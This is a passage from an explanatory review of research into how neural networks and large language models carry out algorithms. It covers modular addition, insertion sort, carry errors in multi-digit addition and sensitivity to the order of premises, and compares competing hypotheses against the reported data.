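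Later work disputes that these are two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the two original networks and found that the first layer of the supposed Clock network also contained midpoints. Its activations were strongest when the two inputs were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the Pizza algorithm. They also trained 703 networks of each type and found that the two types had substantially overlapping values on the measure based on differences. A second measure, which compares how sensitive the output is to each input, separated the types better, but not in every case. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues that both types follow the same abstract procedure, despite low-level differences.

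The two original networks still differ in how their scores depend on the inputs. Researchers disagree about whether that difference marks two algorithms or two versions of one, and the answer depends partly on how much detail an algorithm's description should include. Even if there are two, they don't cover everything networks learn, since only about a third of the perfectly accurate one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in circles.

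### A network that sorts too soon

Researchers sometimes try to settle which algorithm a network uses by teaching it one. They use the CLRS benchmark to train networks on textbook algorithms, showing them the correct intermediate state after each step as well as the final answer. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) tested whether the benchmark's standard network follows the procedure it is taught.

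Insertion sort builds a sorted list from the left. It takes the next number, moves it left until it is in the right place, and repeats. A list of 16 numbers needs 15 insertions. The list can be in order before the last insertion only if the final number is the largest, which is true of about one random list in 16.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos took the component that turns the network's final activations into an answer and applied it to the activations after each earlier step. They did this for 64 lists of 16 numbers.

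| Step | Lists the network's activations already gave in order | Lists that insertion sort had finished |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | 0 |
| 4 | 32 | 0 |
| 10 | 52 | 0 |
| 14 | – | 5 |
| 15 | – | 64 |

The network also predicted the intermediate steps poorly and hardly improved at this during training, while its final answers improved quickly. Together these results are good evidence that it was not doing insertion sort, which the sorted lists alone would not have shown. The results do not show what it was doing instead, and Mylonas and Spyropoulos note that they used the answer component at stages where it does not normally operate.

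They then built a much more constrained network. It could exchange only neighbouring numbers, was given the result of each comparison, and could carry forward only the numbers and a few fixed labels, such as "the number now being inserted". After training on lists of 16, it sorted lists of 64 and 128 perfectly, and its labels matched those of insertion sort at every step. However, without explicit training to recognise when an insertion was complete, it sorted no lists correctly, even at length 16. Its designers had to supply so much of the algorithm that its success is weak evidence of what a less constrained network would learn.

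### The same competence after very different training

Li and colleagues could infer an algorithm from the errors a model made during training because they knew which internal patterns went with which errors. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (Lam-Muir, 2026) describes differences in training that nobody has yet been able to explain this way.

Lam-Muir trained a network of 30 million parameters that runs the same four layers repeatedly before answering. It learned facts about an invented world and answered questions that required following a chain of relations. Finding the neighbour of someone's teacher, for example, takes two steps. One version received the questions as arbitrary symbols and another as English-like sentences. Each moved on to longer chains once it answered more than 95% of new questions correctly. The table gives the number of epochs, or rounds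 of training, that each stage took.

| Steps in the chain | Symbols | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 70 | 13,055 |
| Four | 6 | 8 |
| Five | 1,099 | At least 6,400, and still short of 95% |

The network trained on sentences had mastered two-step questions by epoch 936, whereas the one trained on symbols took until epoch 2,808, so the sentences were not harder in every respect.

During its 13,055 epochs on three-step questions, the sentence network never got more than 3 of 40 four-step questions right, and it got none right at the end. It then learned to answer them in 8 epochs. It might have spent the long stage building a general method that it could quickly extend, or it might have learned something new in those 8 epochs. The low scores during the long stage are consistent with both explanations.

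Probes were only weakly informative. Lam-Muir trained them to predict the right answers to questions that each network did not yet answer correctly. For the sentence network, the probes were right 5.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing among the 40 possible answers and 4.8% for a baseline based on answer frequency. For the symbol network, they were right 10.2% of the time, compared with a baseline of 4.6%.

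Lam-Muir planned to repeat the probe throughout training to see whether this information built up gradually, but never did. The probe used only questions the network still got wrong, and those changed as the network improved, so a change in the probe's score might have reflected the different questions rather than a change in the network. Lam-Muir looked for a fixed set of such questions that covered all 40 answers adequately, but found none that lasted even two consecutive checkpoints.

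The comparison is also limited because it involves two separately trained networks in one artificial world, and because the two kinds of question differ in vocabulary, grammar, length and the order of the relations. The study doesn't test whether the networks learned the same algorithm. To find out more, Lam-Muir proposes transplanting an intermediate result from one question into another and checking whether the network continues the chain from there.

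## Addition mistakes in large language models

Large language models write sums from left to right, which makes carries difficult because the first digit of the answer can depend on the last column. In 147 + 255, the hundreds digits add up to 3, but 7 + 5 carries 1 into the tens, which brings the tens to 10 and carries 1 into the hundreds, so the answer is 402. If 255 were 252, nothing would carry and the answer would be 399.

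Long chains of this kind are rare. Two random digits add up to 8 or less 45% of the time, which never produces a carry, and to 10 or more another 45% of the time, which always does. The carry depends on the column to the right only when the digits add up to 9, which happens 10% of the time. A model that uses the digits one column to the right can determine 90% of the carries into a column, and one that uses two columns can determine 99%.

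### Where the tokens divide

Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers. Both models' tokenizers split numbers into three-digit tokens from the left, so 8302080 became 830, 208 and 0. Writing the number as 8,302,080 changes the groups to 8, 302 and 080. Adding commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

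The familiarity of commas doesn't explain the improvement, since a # in the same places worked about as well. The extra tokens, which might have given the model more room to compute, don't explain it either, since accuracy did not recover when Singh and Strouse added separators without changing the three-digit groups or put extra spaces around the plus sign.

A further test used 1,300 sums, sorted by the length of the answer. With the numbers written without commas, GPT-3.5 got 844 of 900 sums right when the answer had as many digits as one of the numbers being added. When the answer had more digits than both numbers, it got 33 of 400 right. In all but two of the wrong answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong.

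GPT-3.5 could handle a carry that makes the answer longer, though its accuracy without commas, taken alone, might suggest otherwise. With commas, it missed only 25 of all 1,300 sums, so it must have solved at least 375 of the 400 with such a carry. Singh and Strouse suspect that a mismatch between the tokens of the question and those of the answer caused the errors. For example, 8302080 + 3529456 is 11831536, which divides into 118, 315 and 36. The first digit of 315 depends on the last digits of 830 and 352, while the other two depend on the next tokens, 208 and 945. But not every mismatch was harmful. In 600 of the 900 sums that GPT-3.5 handled well, the two numbers being added had different lengths, so their tokens didn't line up with each other.

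Excluding the 400 sums with longer answers, accuracy showed no clear trend with the number of carries. But 53 of the 56 remaining mistakes without commas, and 24 of the 25 with commas, were off by one, nearly always in the last digit of a token. That digit receives any carry from the next token, which the model has not yet written. A three-token answer has only two such digits, however many carries the sum contains. So carries probably caused these mistakes, but the total number of carries was the wrong structural feature to count.

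### The carry effect in children

Children find sums harder when they involve carrying, which psychologists call the carry effect. Opedal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving as Human Learners?*, tested for this effect in models including Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-4 Turbo. They wrote 500 pairs of word problems about, for example, how many more apples one person has than another. The two problems in each pair had the same wording and answer, and all the numbers had three digits, but only one problem required a carry or a borrow.

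Only one of the 23 tests showed a significant difference. Opedal and colleagues suggest that the models calculate differently from people, whose trouble with carrying comes partly from limited working memory.

The evidence for this is weaker than the count suggests. Several models scored too high for a difference to show, including GPT-4 Turbo, which got 99.6% of problems right both with and without carries. GPT-3.5 had a token for every three-digit number, so no carry in its answers had to cross between tokens. All four of the smaller Llama 2 models did about 5 to 7 points worse on problems with carries when they answered directly, but two of them did about 5 points better on those problems when they wrote out their reasoning, so the results are inconclusive.

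### Looking one digit ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed a candidate algorithm that explains why some carries would be hard and others easy. In their account, a model that is about to write a digit looks at the next column only. It adds the digits in that column, ignores everything further right, and guesses if the carry is still uncertain. In symbols, the carry it uses is

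⌊*t*/10⌋ or ⌊(*t* + *c*)/10⌋, chosen at random

where *t* is the sum of the digits in the next column, *c* is the largest carry that could come into that column, and the brackets mean rounding down. For two numbers, *c* is 1. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13. Both 13/10 and 14/10 round down to 1, so the model correctly starts with 4. In 147 + 255, they add up to 9. Since 9/10 rounds down to 0 and 10/10 is 1, the model guesses and wrongly starts with 3 half the time.

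Baeumel and colleagues tested this with five sets of 100 sums. The table shows how often each model got the first digit right. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B are small open models that write one digit per token, and so are the two Gemma 2 models the team tested for a later version of the paper.

| Kind of sum | Example | One-digit lookahead | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
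| No carry, tens digits don't add up to 9 | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Carry into the tens only | 236 + 125 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Tens digits add up to 9, carry comes in | 246 + 155 | 50% | 77% | 81% | 68% | 94% |
| Tens digits add up to 10 or more | 252 + 163 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens digits add up to 9, no carry comes in | 256 + 142 | 50% | 71% | 86% | 75% | 80% |

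Almost all the errors occur where the hypothesis predicts. Of the four models' 178 mistakes on the first digit, 168 were on sums whose tens digits add up to 9. The models were nearly perfect on sums that carry directly from the tens, so carrying itself was not the problem.

Counting carries could even suggest that they make addition easier. With random digits, the tens digits add up to 9 in 18% of three-digit sums without carries, but in only about 6% of those with carries. A model that looked only one digit ahead, and guessed at random whether to carry when the tens digits added up to 9, would therefore get the first digit right in about 91% of sums without carries and 97% of sums with them.

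Llama-3-8B, which can write a three-digit answer as a single token, correctly answered at least 99% of the problems in every set. So Baeumel and colleagues gave it six-digit addition problems, whose answers take two tokens. Its accuracy on the thousands digit, the last digit of the first token, fell sharply when a carry had to pass through hundreds digits that summed to 9. For the larger Llama-3-70B, accuracy on that digit was 79% with no carry, 67% with a direct carry and 48% with a carry that passed through a 9. These errors resemble GPT-3.5's mistakes at token boundaries.

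### Checking the prediction

Baeumel and colleagues also calculated how accurate a model with this limitation should be on ordinary three-digit sums. Two digits can add up to any of 19 values, from 0 to 18. The model is right on 18 of them and guesses on the other, getting it right half the time, so they predicted an accuracy of 18.5/19, or 97.4%, on the first digit. Gemma-7B scored 97.1%, or 98.0% when the prompt included a worked example, which they describe as an almost exact match.

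But the 19 sums are not equally likely. Only one pair of digits adds up to 0, while ten pairs add up to 9. With random digits, the model would have to guess 10% of the time rather than 5%, so its accuracy should be 95%. Gemma-7B's accuracy was higher than this corrected figure, which is not in the paper but follows from the hypothesis.

A model limited to one column could do slightly better than random guessing by always assuming that no carry comes in, which is true 55% of the time when the next column is the last. That would raise its accuracy to 95.5%, the highest it could reach. The later version keeps the 97.4% figure and reports that Gemma-2-9B scored 98.8%, or 99.2% with a worked example. Both scores are higher than 95.5% and 97.4%, but the abstract of the published version still calls the heuristic an "upper bound" on performance.

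The five sets provide a more direct test. When the tens digits add up to 9, a model that ignored the last column would add a carry to the hundreds equally often in sums that need one, like 246 + 155, and sums that don't, like 246 + 152. Adding a carry more often would raise its accuracy on the first kind of sum and lower it on the second by about the same amount, so the two accuracies should add up to about 100%. They add up to 148% for Mistral, 167% for Gemma-7B, 143% for Gemma-2-2B and 174% for Gemma-2-9B, so all four models must have been using some information from the last column.

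Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2-9B scored 94% on one of these sets because it tends to add a carry in uncertain cases. That tendency would raise its score on that set but lower it just as much on the other, where the model still scored 80%.

Probes trained on the models' activations just before the first digit of the answer could identify its last digit less than 24% of the time in Mistral and Gemma, compared with about 10% by chance. However, the model only needs to represent whether the last column adds up to 10 or more, which its activations might encode separately from the digit.

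The strict version of the hypothesis is therefore wrong for these models, but their errors are still concentrated on sums of 9. The models seem to use digits beyond the next column, but unreliably.

### A noisy estimate of the carry

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer a rival explanation in which a model estimates the carry as a quantity. The carry into the hundreds column of 147 + 255 depends on 47 + 55. If we write these as fractions of a hundred, 0.47 + 0.55 = 1.02, and the carry is the whole-number part, 1. Wen and colleagues call 1.02 the carry potential, Φ. In their model, the network perceives

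Φ + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

and rounds the result down. A small error that turns 1.02 into 0.99 would make the answer begin with 3. For 147 + 293, the carry potential is 0.47 + 0.93 = 1.40, so only a much larger error would matter.

A test on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, used 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Mistakes were common when the carry potential was close to a whole number and rare otherwise, as predicted.

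If σ is 0.04 and the digits are otherwise random, the noisy estimate predicts accuracies of 100%, 99%, 72%, 98% and 80% on the five sets above, in the order of the table, and about 97% on ordinary three-digit sums. These figures are much closer than the lookahead's 50% and 95% to what Mistral and the two Gemma models with middling scores achieved, although we chose σ to suit the results. The noisy estimate explains how a model can do better than guessing on sums of 9 without being reliable.

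This explanation predicts slightly more mistakes when a carry comes into a 9 than when none does, but Gemma-2-9B made far fewer with a carry. Assuming that the model tends to overestimate the carry potential would account for this, but would add another adjustable number.

Results from sums with more numbers favour the lookahead hypothesis. With four numbers, the carry into a column can be as high as 3, so more sums leave the next carry uncertain. Baeumel and colleagues predict 88% accuracy on the first digit, or 85% if we again allow for some sums being more common than others. Accuracy fell roughly as they predicted, though it fell further than that when there were many numbers. If the model instead uses a noisy estimate, accuracy should not fall unless σ increases, because the carry potential is near a whole number equally often however many numbers there are. Keeping track of more numbers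 plausibly makes the estimate noisier, but that could explain a decline of any size.

### Sums of up to a hundred digits

*AI-rithmetic*, a Google paper, studied much larger models, all from 2025 or earlier. Each model received 100 addition problems at every length from 1 to 100 digits, with instructions to write only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, which still sometimes failed to use the code or miscopied its result.

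The researchers looked for two kinds of mistake. In a misalignment error, the model shifts one number sideways before adding. The correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but an answer beginning 567900 would match 5555550 + 123456, which is 5679006. The researchers counted an answer as a misalignment error only if at least six digits matched, which would happen with only about 0.002% of random answers.

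The other kind of error involves a close carry, a column whose total, including any carry coming in, is 9 or 10. A model makes a close-carry error if its first wrong digit is one too high just left of a column totaling 9, or one too low just left of a column totaling 10. If a model made off-by-one errors in random places, only about 10% of them would be close-carry errors.

| Model | Mistakes that were misalignment or close-carry errors |
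|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |

Most of Claude's mistakes were close-carry errors, while most of those by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were misalignments. A close-carry error usually made only a few digits wrong, but misalignment tended to corrupt the whole answer.

GPT-5's accuracy was higher when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so it did not fall smoothly with length. Like GPT-3.5, GPT-5 receives numbers as three-digit tokens grouped from the left, so other lengths leave a shorter token at the end. Misalignment errors followed the same cycle of three in GPT-4o and in Claude Opus 4.1, which appears to use similar tokens. The cycle was absent in Gemini and Gemma, which appear to receive digits one at a time.

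The models typically shifted a number by the length of one token, which was three places for GPT-4o and Claude and one place for Gemini and Gemma. The models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, and the researchers suggest that long tokens may help if they are all the same length.

These cycles can mislead anyone who infers an algorithm from accuracy at different lengths. If a study compared only 30-digit and 31-digit sums, the extra step might appear to cause the drop in accuracy. The extra step might instead appear to help if the study compared 32-digit and 33-digit sums. Both effects could come from how the text is divided into tokens.

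Nearly all the models except GPT-5 usually shifted the numbers in the same direction, as if the first number were longer than the second. The researchers think this may reflect the habit of writing the longer number first. A sound method of column addition would not depend on the order of the numbers. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests this property by checking whether models treat A + B and B + A alike.

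### Are the errors independent?

The Google researchers also asked whether one close carry affects the next. They assumed that a model gets each close carry wrong with the same probability *p*, regardless of the others. The chance of getting a sum with *n* close carries right is then

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If the model has a 5% chance (*p*) of getting each close carry wrong, and errors are independent, it has a 46% chance of getting 15 close carries right. Researchers have fitted similar formulas to how accuracy changes with problem length on other tasks.

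To test the assumption, the researchers chose sums with exactly 15 close carries. About a fifth of columns are close carries, so these sums typically had about 75 digits. They set *p* to match each model's overall error rate, then compared where the model made its first mistake with the prediction. For example, if *p* is 5%, the model should make its first mistake at the first close carry in 5% of sums, and at the fifteenth in 2.4%, because by then it has often made a mistake already.

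The predictions were fairly accurate for several models, especially Gemma 3 27B. They missed most clearly at the last close carry, where several models made fewer mistakes than predicted. The researchers connect this with a general rise in accuracy near the end of the answer, where fewer digits remain to the right.

This is good evidence that close-carry errors occur independently of one another. If a model had instead begun making repeated mistakes partway through a sum, its first mistakes would have been distributed differently. But the fit doesn't show that all close carries are equally difficult. If some had a 1% risk of error and others a 30% risk, scattered at random, the first mistakes would follow the same curve, with the average risk as *p*. The fit also doesn't identify the algorithm, because any method that works out each carry separately would produce roughly independent errors.

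### Column addition or a different method

The simplest noisy version of column addition works through the columns correctly but sometimes drops a carry. About 19% of the columns that produce a carry total exactly 10, and the rest total 11 to 19. If carries were dropped at random, the dropped ones would follow the same split. In the mistakes that the Google researchers examined, however, a digit was one too low far more often when the column to its right totaled 10 than when that column had any higher total, so randomly dropped carries don't explain the pattern.

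The noisy estimate fits better, because a total of 9 or 10 puts the carry potential within 0.1 of 1. But a column method could also make carry errors at these totals if it sometimes got a column's total wrong by one, since mistaking 10 for 9 would lose a carry but mistaking 15 for 14 would not.

The digits after the first mistake could help to separate these explanations. Baeumel and colleagues give two typical wrong answers from their small models.

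| Sum | Right answer | Only the carry into the hundreds is wrong | The total of the tens is wrong by one | Typical wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 246 + 155 | 401 | 301 | 391 | 391 |
| 256 + 142 | 398 | 498 | 408 | 400 |

The first answer is what column addition would produce if it lost the carry from the units. The second doesn't fit either kind of mistake. Baeumel and colleagues propose that after a model writes the wrong first digit, it chooses later digits that keep the answer close to the right one. That fits 400 well, but in the first case the closest number beginning with 3 is 399, not 391. It is hard to say more from one example of each. A count of such answers over many sums would be much more useful.

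Sorting close carries by their digits would be another test. A column total of 9 or 10 can come from digits that add up to 9, from digits that add up to 8 with a carry coming in, or from digits that add up to 10 without one. In the last two cases, a mistake about the incoming carry doesn't change the outgoing one, because 8 and 9 both carry nothing and 10 and 11 both carry 1. So a model that looks one column ahead, or passes carries along but sometimes loses one, should make mistakes only when the digits add up to 9, which is a little over half of all close carries if the digits are random. A model that estimates a quantity should make mistakes in all three cases. *AI-rithmetic* groups its results by column total, which combines the three cases.

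Several of the models in that study can also reason before they answer. Their mistakes may have arisen during that reasoning, where they could use a different method from the one Mistral or Gemma uses to write a sum immediately. A close-carry error from Claude could therefore look identical to one from Mistral but have a different cause.

### Later models

The scores in *AI-rithmetic* don't describe the leading models of late 2026, and nobody seems to have published the same test on those. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) note in *Close enough?* that commercial models have become better at arithmetic and often use tools for large calculations. In experiments published in October 2026, they tested small open models without tools to see whether the noisy estimate also explains mistakes in multiplication.

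The formula from Wen and colleagues predicted Qwen3.5-2B's error rates on two-digit multiplication less accurately than assuming a constant rate would have. Accuracy fell as the number of carries rose, but problems without carries, such as 40 × 22, tend to have small digits and zeros, which may make them easier for other reasons.

Qwen3.5-2B's mistakes had a different pattern. When it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the right one 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% for a random wrong digit. The model may track parity more reliably than the digit itself, much as some of the small models trained on rearranged objects computed parity separately. Bolton and colleagues have not yet looked for this inside the network. The smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B was slightly more accurate overall, at 60.8% against 56.4%, but its wrong tens digits had the right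 parity only 69.5% of the time. In similar-sized Llama and Gemma models, which were much less accurate, parity matched no more often than chance.

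## Reordering the premises given to large language models

We can usually list the statements, or premises, of a logic problem or word problem in any order without changing the answer. A method that first works out which premises depend on which should do equally well with every order. Researchers therefore shuffle the premises and check whether a model's accuracy changes.

### Proofs with made-up words

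*Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of this kind, on four models that are now long out of date. The problems used made-up words so that knowledge about the world could not help the models. A problem might include the rule "If ore, then shole" and the fact "Alice is ore". The conclusion always followed from the premises. The model had to write a proof, which counted as correct only if every step was valid.

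In forward order, the rules appear in the order in which the proof uses them. Chen and colleagues measured how far other orders depart from this with Kendall's tau (τ). To calculate it, we take every pair of rules and count the pairs that are in the same order as in the proof (*C*) and the pairs that are reversed (*D*). With *n* rules, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

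Suppose a proof uses rules 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order, but the problem lists them as 2, 4, 1, 3. Three pairs keep their order (2 and 4, 2 and 3, 1 and 3) and three are reversed (2 and 1, 4 and 1, 4 and 3), so τ is (3 − 3)/6 = 0. τ is 1 when the rules are listed in the order the proof uses them and −1 when that order is reversed.

The proofs needed between 4 and 12 rules, with 200 problems of each length. The table shows accuracy on the longest ones.

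| τ | GPT-4-turbo | PaLM 2-L | GPT-3.5-turbo | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (forward) | 96.5% | 88.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% |
| 0.5 | 76.0% | 74.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| 0 | 82.0% | 65.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| −0.5 | 84.5% | 59.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| −1 (backward) | 84.0% | 57.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

PaLM's accuracy fell by more than 30 points from forward to backward order. The two weaker models scored so close to zero in every order except forward that we can't tell from their accuracy which of those orders was hardest.

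When a problem includes only the rules that the proof needs, listing them in forward order gives the proof itself, so a model could copy the list without checking whether each rule applies. Chen and colleagues also mixed in distracting rules, which the proof does not need. With ten of these, accuracy in forward order fell to 57.5% for GPT-4-turbo and 36.5% for PaLM. A model that only copied should have failed almost all of these problems, so both models must have been selecting rules to some extent.

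Chen and colleagues report that distracting rules magnify the effect of rule order. This is clearer in relative terms than in percentage points. Shuffling the rules lowered GPT-4-turbo's accuracy by 16 percentage points with no distracting rules, 23 with five and 18 with ten. Relative to its accuracy with the rules in forward order, the drops were 16%, 29% and 30%. For PaLM, the relative drops were 24%, 40% and 50%.

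### Distance, direction and position

Reordering premises can move linked rules further apart, reverse their order and put them in a different part of the text, all at the same time. Kendall's tau does not separate these effects, as a chain of four rules shows. The third column of the table gives the total number of places between linked rules (1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4). The last column is based on a method that reads the list from top to bottom, applies each rule whose condition it has already established, and starts again at the top if it has not finished.

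| Order of rules | τ | Total distance between linked rules | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | −1 | 3 | 4 |

Reversing the premises leaves the distances between them unchanged, so distance cannot explain why both GPT-4-turbo and PaLM did worse in backward order than in forward order. PaLM's steady decline fits a method that reads forward and has to reread more often as the premises move further from forward order.

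GPT-4-turbo's results are harder to explain this way, because it often did better in backward order than in shuffled orders. With five distracting rules, it scored 72.5% in backward order and averaged 57.2% in the shuffled ones. Chen and colleagues point out that a reasoner can also start from the conclusion and look for a rule that would prove it. This method could use the rules in a reversed list in the order they appear. But shuffling also moves linked rules apart, so distance might explain some of the difference.

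Chen and colleagues tested whether the position of the useful rules mattered by putting them before, among or after ten distracting ones. On eight-rule proofs, PaLM scored 67% or 68% in forward order and 44.5% or 45.5% in shuffled order, wherever the useful rules were. Position made almost no difference in these problems, which were at most about 300 tokens long, but it might matter more in longer texts.

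### Word problems out of sequence

Chen and colleagues also built R-GSM, a set of 220 word problems from GSM8K, each paired with a version whose sentences are in a different order. They kept the final sentence in place and checked by hand that the answer stayed the same.

| Model | Original order | New order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.1% | 85.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 86.4% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 80.5% | 69.1% |
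| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.3% | 51.8% |

These drops probably overstate the effect of a typical reordering. The researchers tried possible orders of each problem until one made a model fail, and used that order if it preserved the answer. Some problems also became easier when reordered. The published percentages imply that GPT-3.5-turbo failed about 52 reordered problems that it had solved in their original order, but solved about 18 that it had missed.

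We can learn more from the wrong answers. In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, loses 10 bills on the way home, spends half the rest, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills. He ends up with 240 bills. The reordered version mentions the lost bills last, though it still says that Thomas lost them on the way home. One model worked through the sentences in order, reached 300 bills and then subtracted 10 to get 290. A procedure that uses each number when it appears would give the same answer. Of GPT-4-turbo's errors on reordered problems whose original versions it had solved, 45% came from overlooking the order of events.

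### Matching the order of the solution

If models tend to use information in the order they receive it, presenting a problem's information in the order its solution uses it should help. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *The Curse of Verbalization*, starting with Befunge, an obscure programming language in which arrows control the direction of reading. They asked GPT-4o what short one-line programs would print. It did best on programs that run only from left to right and much worse on those that start at the right or change direction several times.

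Difficulty with spelling backwards can't easily explain this. Befunge prints the most recently stored letter first, so the left-to-right programs print their letters in reverse, while the right-to-left ones print them as written. However, a right-to-left program begins by jumping from one end of the line to the other, which may itself be confusing.

Zhou and colleagues then turned to mathematics problems that did not present their conditions in the order the solution uses them. They had GPT-4o list the conditions in the order a worked solution used them, then rewrite the problem in that order or in reverse. The reversed version is a useful control because any benefit from rewriting alone should appear in both versions.

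The researchers tested GPT-3.5-turbo on school and competition problems, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on harder competition problems. Every model did better when the conditions appeared in the order the solution used them, whether the researchers required one correct attempt or a majority. Reversed problems were usually harder than the originals, but the effect was smaller, and in two of the four comparisons they were slightly easier. The conditions in the originals were already out of order, so reversing them may not have made the order much worse.

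Giving the premises in the order the solution uses them made DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, more likely to get at least one attempt right, but made little difference to its majority accuracy. The benefit was not greatest when the number of tokens was limited, although Zhou and colleagues had expected it to be, since a convenient order should save the model some searching. The better order therefore does not seem to reduce how much reasoning the model needs.

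The researchers suggest that models learn from human writing to discuss information in the order it appears. To test this, they gave twelve models nonsensical mathematics problems and measured how much each model rearranged the invented terms in its answer. Models that rearranged the terms more tended to rank higher in mathematics and coding. This fits the explanation, but better models differ from weaker ones in many other ways, so the correlation does not show that flexibility in ordering information causes better reasoning.

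### Training on reordered premises

If order sensitivity is a learned habit, training on varied orders should reduce it. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does*, trained three small open models on about 1,000 problems from each of three logic datasets. They then repeated the training with a shuffled copy of each problem added. The table shows average accuracy across the datasets.

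| Model | Usual training, original order | Usual training, shuffled order | With shuffled copies, original order | With shuffled copies, shuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 62.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 54.9% | 52.9% | 63.1% | 62.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 44.2% | 44.5% | 58.7% | 58.4% |

The shuffled copies improved accuracy about equally on problems in the original order and on shuffled ones. After the usual training, the two scores had differed by at most two points, so there was little order sensitivity to remove. The extra copies seem to have helped the models learn the task itself. He and colleagues also compared models after equal numbers of training steps, and shuffling still helped, so longer training doesn't explain the gain.

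The size of the gain is uncertain. When the thoroughness of shuffling in the training premises was varied, Llama-3's accuracy on one dataset went from 76% to 64% and back to 75% as τ rose from about −0.4 to 0. Such erratic changes suggest that training runs differ a lot by chance. Still, accuracy rose for all three models on all three datasets, which would be unlikely by chance.

When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned models on problems whose conditions were out of order, Llama-3.1-8B improved by more than five points on both datasets they used, Mixtral-8x7B got worse by at least seven, and Gemma-3 barely changed.

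Some order sensitivity may also come from the design of the models. In most language models, the activations at each token can draw only on earlier text. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, identify this as the main reason models do worse when a question and its answer options come before the passage they refer to. Similarly, a model that reads "c = 4 + b" before the value of b cannot compute c at that point. It can compute c later, especially if it writes out its reasoning, because each new token can draw on all the premises. Training can also affect how well a model handles the harder orders.

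### Reasoning models in 2026

In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) tested four open reasoning models on sets of either-or statements. For example, one statement might require Ann to be on the blue team or Ben to be on the red team. The models had to decide whether all the statements in a set could be true together and, if so, give an example of how. Shuffling the statements significantly changed accuracy on all four families of problems.

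Shuffling helped on one family of problems, though. Its statements came in groups that linked pairs of variables, and the researchers suggest that these groups led models to settle on a wrong structure too early. Reordering also helped in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), where reversing the premises reduced logical fallacies in most of the models tested, and people show a similar effect.

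In another family, a single statement linked two otherwise separate groups, and moving it had no significant effect. According to Es-sebbani and colleagues, the models often began by restating the problem as an unordered set of constraints. A method that first works out the dependencies might begin the same way.

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested the order of premises separately from their wording. They described lines of 4 to 1,024 people with premises such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked whether one person was in front of another. They reworded that premise as "Bob is behind Amy". GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 answered without writing any reasoning.

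| Change to the prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (same prompt sent again) | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Premises reshuffled | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| All premises reworded | 84.1% | 82.4% |
| Reshuffled and reworded | 84.1% | 82.9% |

Wording mattered far more than order here. But the premises were already in random order, so this comparison does not show whether forward order would have been easier.

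Written reasoning almost eliminated both effects. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 scored 99.9% on the original prompts and 99.4% on prompts that Jiang and Zhai had both reshuffled and reworded. With 2,048 people, it scored 94% and 65%, but these prompts also used a different pattern of rewording, so length may not be the only reason the scores were lower.

### Sensitive methods and order-blind shortcuts

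Some sound methods are sensitive to the order of the premises and some are not, and the same is true of shortcuts. Whether order affects a model's answers therefore does not by itself show whether the model reasons carefully or takes shortcuts.

| Method | Is each step sound? | Does order affect accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the dependencies, then follow them | Yes | No |
| Read once from top to bottom, applying each rule that already applies | Yes | Yes |
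| Use every rule or number in the order listed | No | Yes |
| Add up the numbers and ignore the variables | No | No |

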